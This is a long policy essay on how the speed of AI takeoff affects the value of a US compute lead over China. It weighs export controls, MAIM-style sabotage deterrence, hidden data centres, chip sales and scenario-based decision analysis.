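A slower takeoff makes a head start less threatening, so a leader that relies on one has less to fear from rivals. But a tenfold compute lead remains just as threatening, and rivals have longer to act against it. A country that hopes to win by having many more chips should therefore worry more about preventive action if it expects a slow takeoff than if it expects a fast one. If a slow takeoff lasts many years, though, rivals can also build their own chips or negotiate, and they may much prefer these options to war.

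The three-month response time is a guess. A state that had prepared in advance might need weeks, while one that had to persuade a sceptical government might need a year. A rival could succeed even in the first case by acting before takeoff starts, but it would then have to act on a prediction.

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work, with China as the country threatening sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through cyberattacks, sabotage or something worse. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that America would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and America doesn't back down, which could lead to a world war.

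These are one person's guesses, and the premises affect one another. For instance, China would be less likely to attack if it expected America to fight. But if the guesses are right, they change the value of a lead, because they imply a 42% chance that China would take away at least six months of America's lead, which is nearly all of it at present.

### Hidden and fortified data centres

Most frontier AI development happens in a few very large buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no country can currently defend such buildings against hypersonic missiles. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, or six to ten years instead of the usual two, and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, or threaten other targets until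 the work stopped.

If takeoff comes within a few years, a country that hasn't already started building underground datacenters will probably have to rely on above-ground ones, which rivals can attack more easily. If takeoff comes later, the country could finish building underground in time. Short timelines therefore make MAIM more workable, even though a fast takeoff makes it less so.

Better security for AI projects wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if the projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A frightened rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

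Dispersing the chips has a similar effect. Suppose the follower in the two-country example has to destroy 90% of the leader's chips to draw level, and each attack on a site has an 80% chance of success. If the chips are split equally among five data centres, the follower has to destroy all five, and its chance of success is 33%. If they are split among a hundred, it has to destroy at least ninety, and its chance is less than 1%. Attacking sites all over the country would also look like a full-scale war. However, dispersal only works if the leader can run its research across many sites, and Delaney notes that compute is still very centralised.

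*AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that armed forces will keep lists of the data centres that train and run military AI, as they did for airfields and missile silos during the Cold War. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that data centres can be military targets, but they are weak evidence about whether China would bomb one in Texas in peacetime, because Iran was already at war with a much stronger country.

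A government can't easily prepare for both MAIM and a race. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should avoid the highest level of security, because rivals need to be able to monitor AI projects and disrupt them without missiles. Aschenbrenner wants tight security, because a lead is worth little if China can steal it. But tight security also makes laboratories harder to monitor and leaves a worried rival with fewer ways to respond short of a missile strike.

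### Restraint, resilience and talks

Like deterrence, a promise from the leader not to use a decisive advantage against its rivals could make its lead less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could make such a promise believable. If rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to crush them with it, convincing them otherwise would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs. If they were only worried about this, which the paper treats as more realistic, smaller reassurances might be enough to keep them from attacking.

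Delaney suggests that American developers might reassure rivals by training their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect Russia to trust American promises of peaceful use at all. A promise also becomes harder to enforce as the leader's advantage grows, because a country that no longer fears anyone can break its word.

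Several researchers at RAND prefer resilience. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States and China to combine it with mutual restraint and assurances, in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, model their strategy on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. They hope to deter conflict by making AI systems and what they depend on harder to disrupt, without slowing American progress. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which keeps AI projects deliberately vulnerable. Resilience might work well if a country can survive being second to AGI. But if the first country could dominate the rest, a more resilient American AI industry would give China even more to fear.

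Rivals could also agree to halt together. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and because nobody could verify it. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about verification. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections, which could support an agreement that both sides can enforce.

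After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios. The channel could be useful under MAIM, because a government whose training run failed for no clear reason could ask the other about it before assuming sabotage. It would help less with Arnold's problem, because a hotline would not let either government inspect the other's data centres, and each would have a motive to lie about a recursion.

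## What is a lead worth if takeoff is slow?

A slow takeoff gives rivals years to build their own chips, which might seem to make a compute lead worth little. In *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Manheim goes further and argues that policies about where companies make chips will matter little however fast AI develops. If takeoff comes soon, he argues, it will run on chips from today's factories, because new factories and power stations take years to build. If AI instead adds one to five percentage points to annual growth by 2030, he expects models to spread around the world long before the extra growth gives any country a decisive advantage, so the country that uses AI best will gain most, whoever made the chips.

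Manheim treats chips as capital, which tends to move where it earns the most. On this view, an export ban works like a large tax that smugglers and middlemen pay to keep trading, much as Russia still sells its oil under sanctions. He imagines a world in which China makes every chip and has electricity at half the price. If OpenAI would pay twice as much as Chinese companies to use those chips, someone would build data centres to serve OpenAI.

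Two people who work on chip policy replied in the comments. One is probably Peter Wildeford, since Manheim calls him Peter and Wildeford describes his work on export controls in similar terms elsewhere on the forum. The other is Erich Grunewald, who has researched Chinese chipmaking.

Peter objected that Manheim had left out most of the plausible futures. He thinks China could largely catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but probably not before, so controls could matter a lot if takeoff comes within the next decade. He also doubts that we can separate owning chips from using AI, because a country without enough chips can't run models for its own businesses. Like Heim, he expects ten times the compute to support ten times as many AI agents, even when both countries have equally good models. As for Russian oil, Peter points out that Russia has had to sell it for about $15 to $20 a barrel less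 than the market price, so sanctions can hurt even when they leak.

A country with ten times as many AI workers as an otherwise identical rival doesn't produce ten times as much, because an economy also needs people, machines and land. Suppose output rises with AI labour raised to a fixed power, roughly equal to AI's share of all income. If that share is 5%, ten times as many AI workers make the economy 12% larger. At 20% they make it 58% larger, and at 50% they more than triple it. A given compute lead is therefore worth little at the start of a slow takeoff, when AI's share of income is small, and much more towards the end, provided the lead lasts that long.

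### How long each policy takes to work

Grunewald's reply was mostly about timing. He estimated that a company needs six to twelve months to buy and install chips, and another six to eighteen to develop a model with them. Limits on chip sales therefore start to affect new AI models after a year or two, though they affect the running of existing models sooner. Limits on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect. Grunewald thought that new limits adopted in 2025 would begin to affect Chinese models around 2030. Building new factories takes even longer. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and took about five years to start production, and its customers then had to install the chips and train models on them.

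The table applies these delays to decisions taken at the start of 2027. It shows how long each policy would have been affecting AI models by the time takeoff begins.

| Start of takeoff | New limits on chip sales (delay of 1–2 years) | New limits on chipmaking machines (about 5 years) | New factories (6–7 years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2028 | no time | no time | no time |
| January 2030 | 1–2 years | no time | no time |
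| January 2033 | 4–5 years | about 1 year | no time |
| January 2037 | 8–9 years | about 5 years | 3–4 years |

The first row means that a government expecting a takeoff in 2028 has little left to decide about hardware, except whether to enforce its existing rules. Controls are still relevant to such a takeoff because older measures are already having an effect. Allowing more chip sales takes effect about as fast as a ban, and a later government can't take back chips that have been sold.

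Manheim counted the time until takeoff begins, which makes sense if takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, policies can still take effect after it begins. If takeoff starts in 2030 and lasts five years, new limits on chipmaking machines would affect Chinese models for the last three of those years, and new American factories would help for the last one or two. The policies that take longest to work are therefore worth more in a slow takeoff than Manheim allows.

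Manheim conceded that takeoff dates lie on a spectrum, and that if takeoff is two to six years away, it matters a lot which country's companies have the technical lead. He also decided that the location of factories matters more than he had thought, because a buyer can't reliably check a finished chip for hidden back doors, so American and Chinese companies will trust different suppliers. Grunewald then persuaded him that renting chips abroad is a poor substitute for owning them, and Manheim added a note to the top of the post saying that export controls probably do matter.

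He did not concede that policy on chip *production* matters much. He replied that a measure that starts to work in 2030 is no use to anyone who expects takeoff by then. He also still thought that in the fastest scenarios the world would mainly need cooperation to keep AI under control, and that fights over hardware make cooperation harder. The discussion therefore weakened his broader argument more than the claim in his title. He ended by calling the matter "very much unclear" and asking for more explicit models.

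### If adoption sets the pace

Manheim's gradual scenario resembles the one in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject a fast takeoff. In their account, a better model changes nothing by itself. Someone has to build a product with it, then people and organisations have to change how they work, and each stage has its own speed limit.

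Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, even if the underlying methods improve arbitrarily fast. Their main example is electricity. Its productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AlphaZero, which mastered board games within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

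If businesses take 40 years to reorganise around AI, America's present seven-month lead in models is almost worthless, because it is only about 1.5% of that time. A country that reorganised in 30 years would gain far more than it could from having each new model seven months early. A review of *AI as Normal Technology* in the law journal Jotwell notes that buying more Nvidia chips doesn't speed up this kind of change. In a later presentation, Narayanan advised governments to make society more resilient and help AI spread.

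A lead in compute holds its value better than a lead in models, because wider adoption requires more chips. If AI use rose from 2% of working hours to 20%, and each of those hours took as much computing as before, a country would need ten times the compute. In a country with few chips, the chip supply might limit adoption before slow-moving organisations did. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, cites public statements by leaders at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek that a shortage of advanced chips is the main constraint on their ambitions. American companies have more chips, so they are more likely to be held back by slow-moving organisations. If so, extra chips are worth more to China than to the United States, which is a reason for China to want them and for a rival to withhold them.

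AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The speed limits are most convincing for hospitals, courts and factories. A software intelligence explosion doesn't need any of those to change, because it would happen inside a few AI companies, which already use their own models heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor have since addressed that possibility more directly. Their list of essays in *At a glance* includes one from May 2025 arguing that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects, and one from August 2026 arguing from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Evidence about today's agents supports a slow takeoff for now, but we can't infer from it what agents will do in 2029.

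Members of the two camps wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The three from the AI Futures Project still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade.

Weapons are an exception to slow adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). An attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change, so a government could use a small lead in finding software flaws against a rival while its own economy had barely changed. They think defenders can use the same tools and that hostile states can match the best models within months. That would limit how long such an advantage lasts, though a few months could be long enough for a cyberattack.

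### The case for selling chips to China

Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, call chip controls a modest measure of the sort that countries routinely use to protect a lead in innovation. They say reasonable people can disagree about how strict to make them. They object to controls only as a way of keeping dangerous capabilities out of everyone's hands, because freely available models are at most a few months behind the best. They quote the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote that he could understand treating AI as "normal" and letting Nvidia export powerful chips to China, but they don't themselves conclude that the chips should be exported because AI is normal.

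David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and a supporter of some chip sales to China, argued in August 2025 that the evidence was against a fast takeoff. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models had different strengths. People who feared AI, he said, had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind. He thought overtaking "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff. He concluded that AI would produce a balance of power instead of one dominant system, though he allowed that this could change.

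Sacks's evidence shows that no company had started a runaway takeoff by August 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one will. In the model of research described earlier, companies can overtake one another for years before AI does enough of the research for the loop to sustain itself. A year after his post, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that parts of that loop were starting to appear, though people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the data centres.

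Sacks's evidence also concerns companies more than countries. He was pleased that five major American companies were competing on the best models, but evenly matched American companies don't create a balance of power between the United States and China.

The statement doesn't mention chip sales, and a slow takeoff doesn't by itself justify them. A slow takeoff makes a lead of a few months less valuable, but having many more AI workers for many years could still be worth a lot. The case for selling chips also requires either that the seller gains more than it loses by equipping a rival, or that refusing to sell would soon backfire. If both countries just want to be richer, trade in chips can benefit both, as trade usually does. But if each mainly wants to be stronger than the other, the price has to make up for whatever the buyer does with the chips over the next several years.

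Sacks also continued to describe AI as a race. In January, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race. This is consistent with his earlier view only if winning means leading a long commercial contest.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has offered a different reason to sell chips to China: it is only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. If he is right, refusing to sell would gain America very little at any speed of takeoff. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, rejects the claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, arguing that Huawei can't catch Nvidia.

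Production estimates support McGuire. Feith cites IFP figures for 2026 output, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip, of about 6.89 million for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. American output is therefore 43 to 111 times as large. Even if Huawei's output doubled every year relative to America's, which would be extraordinarily fast, Huawei would need between five and seven years to catch up.

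Both men have a stake in this debate. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells to China, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) describes Sacks as a technology founder and investor. An investor in technology companies, like an administration that wants few rules for them, benefits if people expect AI to develop gradually. Anthropic has the opposite interest in controls, so looking at who profits doesn't settle who is right.

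### Do controls make China's chip industry stronger?

The better argument for selling chips to China, made directly in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, is that refusing to sell speeds up China's own chip industry. Most Chinese models are designed for Nvidia's chips, but developers including DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun to adapt new models to Chinese ones. China's long-term plan is to sell its chips and models together to other countries. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) agrees that Chinese policymakers have reason to push harder for a fully self-reliant supply chain. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was trying to localise nearly every major part of that supply chain in response to export controls.

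The effect is probably strongest in software. RAND noted in 2025 that no Chinese company could match the programs and networking equipment that make large groups of Nvidia chips work together. Developers have little reason to write substitutes for a competitor with worse hardware if they can buy Nvidia chips. When they can't, they have to write the substitutes, and everyone who later uses Chinese chips benefits.

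Catching up quickly is harder in hardware. RAND estimated that China would need about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to replace a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, with more electricity and more complicated engineering. Grunewald points out that SMEE, a Chinese company founded to make the machines that print circuits onto chips, still had almost no market share after 23 years. He expected China to lack the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, for at least another five years. Without them, Chinese factories can still make decent AI chips, but fewer of them and at a higher cost.

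Manheim thought a decade of heavy investment could overcome much of this. Comments on his post cite an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. The forecast shows that China was already investing heavily, but not how much of that investment the controls caused.

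If controls do speed up the growth of China's own industry, the harm to the United States depends on when takeoff happens. In this illustration, the United States adds 100 units of compute a year. If it sells freely to China, China adds 50 units a year and its own industry matures in 2040. If it refuses, China adds only 10 units a year, but its industry matures in 2037.

| Period | China's yearly compute if America sells | China's yearly compute if America refuses |
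| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–2036 | 50 | 10 |
| 2037–2039 | 50 | 100 |
| 2040 onwards | 100 | 100 |

Refusing to sell chips to China gives America a bigger advantage for ten years and a smaller one for the three after that. If the contest is decided before 2037, the boost to China's chip industry comes too late to affect the outcome. Someone who expects a fast takeoff by 2030 can therefore ignore the objection that refusing to sell spurs that industry. The objection matters much more to someone who expects a takeoff in the late 2030s, or a slow one that is still going on then.

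The illustration leaves out two opposing effects. As Peter argued in a comment on Manheim's post, AI helps design chips and find new materials, so a country with less AI may also build up its chip industry more slowly. But a China with an independent chip industry could sell chips abroad and would no longer have to fear being cut off.

Lifting the controls now wouldn't undo whatever boost they have already given China's chip industry. In a 2026 forum comment, Wildeford lists restrictions in 2022, 2023 and 2024, followed by a loosening in late 2025, and says that most of the diplomatic harm to America has already happened. China has learned that Washington can cut off its supply, and would be unwise to depend on American chips again whatever this year's rules allow. American sales could still take customers from Huawei, though, so there is still an argument for selling, but a weaker one than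 before.

A government can also treat chips and chipmaking machines differently. If it sells China chips but withholds the machines, Huawei loses customers and still can't expand easily. The reverse makes little sense if the worry is Chinese self-sufficiency, because it gives China both a reason to build its own chip industry and the means to do so.

### What a lead is still worth

A slow takeoff could still end with one country decisively ahead. According to Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano accepts this for major powers, though not for smaller actors such as companies. But Christiano's slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in four years, is much more extreme than Manheim's or Narayanan and Kapoor's. In Manheim's scenario, even if all the extra growth stayed in America for a decade, the American economy would end up only about 10% to 60% larger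 than otherwise. That would be a serious advantage in a long rivalry, but it wouldn't let America disarm its rivals. A reader of Kokotajlo's review pointed to the European colonial powers, which overran much of the world during a technological change that took generations. But the countries they overran were mostly far behind them, and they never dominated one another to the same degree.

A lead has to last for years to produce an outcome like Christiano's, and a fixed stock of chips doesn't provide a lead that lasts. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, all the chips in use today will make up less than 3% of the total in three years. The leader therefore has to keep winning the competition for new chips. One large shipment to China in 2027 would matter little by the early 2030s, but a permanent change in what Nvidia is allowed to sell would matter much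 more.

A slow takeoff can make it harder for the leader to fund new chips from revenue. Sacks estimated that open models provide 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. On those figures, a customer pays five to ten times as much in total to get the last 10% to 20% of capability. Some will, but many businesses won't, and they have longer to switch if the best models don't keep pulling ahead quickly. Foreign governments may also hold back, out of concern for their sovereignty. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) disputes the belief in Washington that America can "lock in" its advantage, and questions whether other countries will readily give up sovereignty for access to technology that America controls.

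The leader can also bargain with its lead, and a slow takeoff leaves time for talks. Wildeford thinks China would agree to a mutual pause only if the alternative were a race it was losing, and that America should therefore give up its chip controls only as part of a treaty. This strategy works best if Beijing believes it is losing a race. Chan says Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency and on AI for the physical world, partly because they lack chips and money and partly because of the government's priorities. A government that cares more about robots in its factories than about superintelligence would still want the chips, but it might not agree to a pause to get them.

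China has something to bargain with too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* reports that in 2023 China processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths, which manufacturers use in electric motors, magnets for data-centre cooling and parts of powerful computers. If each country can cut off something the other needs, each has reason to find a substitute, and the longer takeoff lasts, the more likely both are to find one. An American government that wants to trade its compute lead for an agreement would probably get better terms in 2027 than in 2035.

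## How can a government choose before it knows the speed of takeoff?

A government has to set its chip policy years before anyone can be sure how fast takeoff will be. It can describe several possible futures and look for policies that do well in most of them, or it can assign probabilities to those futures and calculate which policy is best on average. The first method exposes hidden assumptions, but a government can't use it to work out how much a lead is worth. The second method allows that calculation, but a small change in an uncertain number can change which policy looks best.

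### Eight possible worlds

In 2022, Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible in some key technologies, but after he left office he was less sure of the future. In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in Foreign Affairs. They describe eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard for rivals to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best models or concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later.

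| Superintelligence? | Copying | Is China racing? | Main advice to Washington |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, enforce the strictest possible chip controls, and seek mutual restraint, though it would be fragile |
| Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead, and slow down when safety requires it |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep pace, but concentrate on defences against cyber and biological attack |
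| Yes | Easy | No | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| No | Hard | Yes | Fund research for the long term, and keep chip controls that don't hinder American sales abroad |
| No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and spread the benefits |
| No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad quickly, perhaps by releasing safe versions openly |
| No | Easy | No | Compete for customers abroad, and let expected revenue guide investment |

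Sullivan and Feldman advise the government to test each policy against the world it thinks most likely. They say it should then prepare for the most dangerous worlds, even if they are unlikely, and prefer policies that work in several worlds or that it can reverse.

Sullivan and Feldman's question about superintelligence concerns how far AI advances, not how fast. If superintelligence arrives after fifteen years of steady progress, the top half of the table applies, where they think even a narrow lead could be decisive. But a seven-month lead would be worth little in a takeoff that slow. The answers also depend partly on what the United States does. Stricter chip controls make copying harder, and they expect China to start racing "overnight" if America reaches superintelligence.

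Other scenario studies divide up the future differently. RAND has published scenarios about AGI governance, and its *AI and Geopolitics* treats AI systems as a new set of actors that states will have to work with. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from an expert workshop, concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. That is sensible, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide what to prepare for first.

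*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* focuses on a single future. It assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines what happens between states, and that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. These assumptions make prediction easier, but the predictions are reliable only if the assumptions are. Kokotajlo's correction showed that a lead measured in ideas can grow while the same lead measured in months stays constant or shrinks.

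### When does keeping a lead pay?

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose keeping a lead costs 10, and the lead is worth 100 in a fast takeoff and 5 in a slow one. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, keeping the lead pays when:

100 × p + 5 × (1 − p) > 10

This is true whenever p is above about 5%. Even Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, has put the chance of a fast one at about one in three, so the argument for keeping the lead looks almost settled.

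Now suppose a fast takeoff has a 40% chance of provoking a conflict, because a rival would rather attack than be dominated. In a conflict, the leader loses 150 and doesn't get the prize. The lead is then worth 60% × 100 − 40% × 150 = 0 in a fast takeoff. It is still worth 5 in a slow one, so however likely a fast takeoff is, the lead is worth less than its cost of 10.

| Chance that a fast takeoff provokes conflict | Worth of the lead in a fast takeoff | Chance of a fast takeoff above which the lead pays |
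| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 5% |
| 10% | 75 | 7% |
| 20% | 50 | 11% |
| 30% | 25 | 25% |
| 40% | 0 | it never pays |

A risk of conflict below 20% has little effect on the decision. Between 20% and 40%, the risk determines the decision, and a better understanding of its rival would help a government more than further research on takeoff speed.

The result also depends on what the government would face without a lead. Suppose a fast takeoff would carry a 15% chance of the same conflict even if neither side had a lead, because each would fear the other. A fast takeoff would then be worth 0 with the lead and −22.5 without it, and keeping the lead would be the better choice if the chance of a fast takeoff were above about 29%. So the table understates the value of a lead if much of the danger comes from the technology rather than from who is ahead.

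There is little evidence about how large these risks are. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of the simulation exercise Intelligence Rising, in which the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That was a judgement made within a game, so it illustrates the concern but is not evidence of how large the risk is.

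An advocate of a lead could answer that 100 is far too low a value for a prize that might include control of the world's future. If the prize is 10,000 and there is no risk of conflict, the lead is worth pursuing whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above 0.05%. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.05% from one ten times larger or smaller, so the decision depends on the assumed size of the prize. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging.

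A government can test such a large number by checking what else it would justify. If it valued dominance at 10,000 and war at −150, it should accept a 98% chance of war for a 2% chance of dominance. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble with a nuclear power, so either the value for dominance is too high or the value for war is not negative enough. If war is valued at −15,000 instead, a 40% chance of war again cancels the expected gain from dominance.

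The expected value of a compute lead and the danger of pursuing one also rest on the same belief, that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. Anyone who values a lead for that reason should expect rivals to react more strongly than they would to an ordinary trade dispute.

A compute lead brings the large payoff only if takeoff is actually fast, but a rival that fears a fast takeoff may start a war even if takeoff turns out to be slow. If the lead in a slow takeoff is worth 5 without a war and −150 with one, even a 5% chance of war lowers its expected value to 95% × 5 − 5% × 150, or about −3.

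A government doesn't have to decide everything at once. Suppose there is no risk of conflict, the chance of a fast takeoff is 4%, and the government can pay 2 now and the other 8 a year later. Committing the full 10 at the start loses 1.2 on average. Paying 2 now, and the other 8 only if the evidence shows that takeoff will be fast, gains about 1.7 on average.

This supports Sullivan and Feldman's preference for policies that a government can reverse, provided the evidence arrives in time. It also gives an uncertain government a reason to withhold chips for now, since the government can sell chips later but can't take them back once they are sold. Withholding isn't fully reversible either, because China will remember being cut off.

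### Which policies help in which worlds

The value of chip controls depends more on the scenario than the value of most other policies does. Controls could matter enormously in a fast takeoff, but only if they have already had time to work. Sullivan and Feldman think controls would become essentially useless if China had a good alternative to American chips. If copying were easy for other reasons, such as distillation or theft, controls would still delay China somewhat.

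A government can also protect model weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it behaves. Sullivan and Feldman see little benefit from secrecy in a world where AI levels off and copying is easy, but that depends on why copying is easy. Better security does the most good when spies are stealing weights, because it makes copying harder. It achieves much less if the ideas spread through published papers and people changing jobs.

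Verification could help a country keep a lead or support an agreement, because a system that finds smuggled chips could also help two countries count each other's chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or location signals. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said these requirements might be infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a claim by Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, which makes his account more believable.

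A government gives up little by talking with rivals, and talks could help at any takeoff speed, although those held so far don't limit anyone's compute. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says Washington expects the new dialogue with China to cover how to test models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

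| Policy | In a fast takeoff | In a slow takeoff | If copying is easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls | Very valuable if they already work, but may provoke rivals | Worth more as AI does more of the economy's work, until China makes enough of its own chips | Less valuable, though copied models still need chips to run |
| Protecting model weights | Very valuable, because one theft could erase the software gap | Moderately valuable | Very valuable against theft, much less so against other copying |
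| Verification | Essential for a joint halt, but too slow to build once takeoff starts | Useful against smuggling, with time to improve it | Still useful, because chips are easier to count than ideas |
| Talks with rivals | Useful for avoiding false alarms, with little time for a treaty | More time for a treaty, but less urgency | Helped by a shared interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists |
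| Wider use of AI at home and abroad | Too slow to matter much | Very valuable | Very valuable |

A government that doesn't know whether takeoff will be fast or slow should probably start with security, verification and talks, which are useful in either case. It still has to decide about chip controls, which requires knowing what they are meant to achieve.

Harithas of CSIS argues that the chip controls have no clear measure of success, so analysts measure whatever is easiest to count and call the controls a success one month and a failure the next. He would judge them by whether China can gather enough chips for at least one company to match the best American models.

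Harithas's measure is a good one for someone who expects a fast takeoff, in which the best project may be all that matters. In a slow takeoff, it makes more sense to compare how much AI work each country can do in a year. A government that wants a treaty should ask whether the controls make China more willing to sign one. If a Chinese company matched the best American model while China as a whole stayed short of chips, the controls would have failed by Harithas's measure but might still be succeeding by the other two.

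### American chip policy in December 2026

US policy does not clearly fit either a fast or a slow takeoff. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed off limits. Under the January rule in the Federal Register, officials review each sale separately, and China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do.

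*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. That is almost a fifth of the total that CSIS projected for China at the end of 2025. But none had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Beijing had also been encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips.

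In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export controls by renting chips in other countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, less than 1% of what the largest American training runs used when CSIS made its count. The government had approved 200 times that number for Tencent alone.

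National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Existing operators have 90 days to get a licence or stop serving these customers. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It doesn't restrict computing for shopping and social media recommendation systems, which suggests the government is mainly worried about Chinese companies developing advanced models.

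The rule could make a noticeable difference. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites IFP estimates that rented foreign chips supply about 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips about 22%. If America has ten times China's compute, with both sources included in China's total, ending the rentals would raise the ratio to about 13, and ending the smuggling too would raise it to between 18 and 19. At the exchange rates used earlier, ending the rentals would add one to three months to the lead in models, and ending both would add three to six.

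How much of this happens will probably depend on enforcement. The government had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025, and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. Some data centres that lose their Chinese customers may earn more by smuggling the chips into China. Some Chinese companies that rent the chips, including Alibaba and ByteDance, both build advanced models and run ordinary services, so officials will have trouble telling which use a licence would support.

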